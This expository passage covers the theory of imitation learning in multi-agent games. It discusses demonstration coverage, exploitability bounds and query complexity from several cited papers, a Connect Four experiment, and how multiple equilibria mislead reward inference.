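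Knowing the dynamics perfectly would not make up for gaps in the demonstrations. Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025) prove in *Learning Equilibria from Data* that any method that learns from a fixed set of demonstrations produces exploitable policies in some games, even with unlimited data and fully known transitions.

### Situations that good players avoid

That proof belongs to a recent line of theory on how much data an imitator needs before its policies have low exploitability. The crucial quantity is coverage, which depends on the states that come up when one player switches to the strategy that best exploits the imitator and the other plays as the expert does. Each state has a ratio, which is how often this play reaches it divided by how often it appears in the demonstrations. If the largest ratio is 10, this play reaches some state ten times as often as the demonstrations do. The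 ratio is infinite if this play can reach a state that never appears in the demonstrations.

*Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (Freihaut, Viano and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-state game in which an opponent can exploit a player who imitates an expert. From state 1, the second player moves the game either to state 2, where neither player gains anything, or to state 3, where the two play a guessing game that favours the first player. An expert second player always chooses state 2, so the demonstrations contain no play in state 3. An imitator of the first player therefore doesn't learn what to do there, and an opponent can take advantage of this by choosing state 3, which would be a mistake against the expert.

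Inverse reinforcement learning can't solve this problem without further assumptions. The recording suggests that the second player wants to avoid state 3, but it doesn't show which guesses win there. A prior or a known formula for the payoffs could provide that information.

The alternative is to query the expert during training. The first method to do this without a separate tool for computing best responses was guaranteed to reach an exploitability of ε with about 1/ε⁸ queries. The later paper reduces this to 1/ε², which is the best possible dependence on ε. Making the target ten times stricter now multiplies the bound by 100 instead of 100 million. The improved algorithm fixes one player to the expert's policy, explores until it has reached every state that the other player can reach with reasonable probability, and clones the expert's answers there. The approach extends to general-sum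 games, and the data it needs does not grow exponentially with the number of players, but the two-player bound still grows with the cube of the number of states.

In *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation*, Viano, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) bound the number of expert queries using the number of features that describe the states, rather than the number of states. The bound grows with the fourth power of the number of features. In a 3 × 3 grid game with 72 states, a description based on the players' relative positions has 80 features, whereas a separate entry for each state and action needs 288. The shorter description makes the fourth-power term about 168 times smaller, and it led to faster learning in the experiment. Good features can also help when learning from a fixed recording. Behavioural cloning stayed exploitable with both descriptions, but its exploitability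 fell to zero with features from a linear neural network.

They also tested a neural version on Connect Four, where a perfect first player always wins and the imitators could learn from an optimal solver. Playing first against an opponent trained to exploit it, the new method won 21% of games, still far from perfect play, while plain cloning won none. Against the weakest opponent, the new method won 97% and plain cloning 54%. The researchers varied the opponents' errors but not the expert's.

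With more players, even a perfect copy of the recorded behaviour may be exploitable. Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026), in *Matching Multiple Experts*, show that matching how often the experts visit each state isn't enough to prevent this, because different joint actions can produce the same visits but very different rewards. Matching the actions as well is enough only if the experts visit every state.

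A better guarantee holds if every expert has a dominant strategy, one that is best whatever the others do. If each cloned policy differs from its expert's by at most δ on average, no player can gain more than about nδ/(1 − γ)² by deviating, where n is the number of players. This bound grows only linearly with n, but it can still be weak. With ten players, δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the bound is 10, ignoring constants, which is half the largest possible gain. Most competitive games also lack dominant strategies.

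All these guarantees assume that the experts play an equilibrium. Random mistakes would improve coverage, because a player who enters state 3 by mistake in 10% of games brings the ratio there down to at most 10. But the first player may also make mistakes in state 3, and the theorems don't cover learning from those. An interactive method has the same problem if its expert gives poor advice in unfamiliar positions.

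### More than one equilibrium

Every equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game has the same value, which makes the performance gap a sensible objective. Let (F, G) and (F′, G′) be two equilibria. Then

v(F, G) ≥ v(F′, G) ≥ v(F′, G′) ≥ v(F, G′) ≥ v(F, G).

Each inequality holds because one of the players is using a best response. The chain starts and ends with the same number, so all the terms are equal. The gap v(F, ĝ) − v(f̂, G) is therefore zero under the true reward, even if the experts play a different equilibrium from the one Wang and Klabjan's algorithm finds.

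In a general-sum game, the two returns no longer cancel, so the observer has to add up each player's shortfall, and the total depends on which equilibrium the algorithm finds. Suppose two players each earn 2 if they meet on the left, 1 if they meet on the right and nothing if they miss each other. The experts always meet on the right, which is an equilibrium because neither gains by going left alone. If the algorithm finds the equilibrium on the left, it tests each expert against a partner who goes left. Each expert then earns 0 instead of 2, so the total shortfall is 4 although neither made an error.

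The inferred reward can then be wrong. If the algorithm always finds the equilibrium with the higher returns, swapping the values of left and right reduces the gap to zero, so the observer concludes that the players prefer right. This is the same error as assuming that the drivers on the short cut minimise their average travel time.

Measuring exploitability, or holding the partner's recorded policy fixed as decentralised methods do, avoids the false shortfall. Going right is the best response to a partner who goes right, whichever side is worth more. But the recording then can't show which side is worth more without an assumption about how the players settled on an equilibrium. A large enough bonus for randomness can leave a mean-field game with a single equilibrium, but the observer must then assume that the players choose fairly randomly.

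Pooling recordings from different groups can make matters worse, though it does no harm in two-player zero-sum games, where, as Freihaut and colleagues point out, mixtures of equilibria are also equilibria. Suppose half the pairs in the meeting game always go left and the other half always go right. An observer who estimates each player's policy separately finds that each player goes left half the time. Two players who chose that way independently would miss each other in half their games, so the observer would infer poor coordination even though every recorded pair always met.
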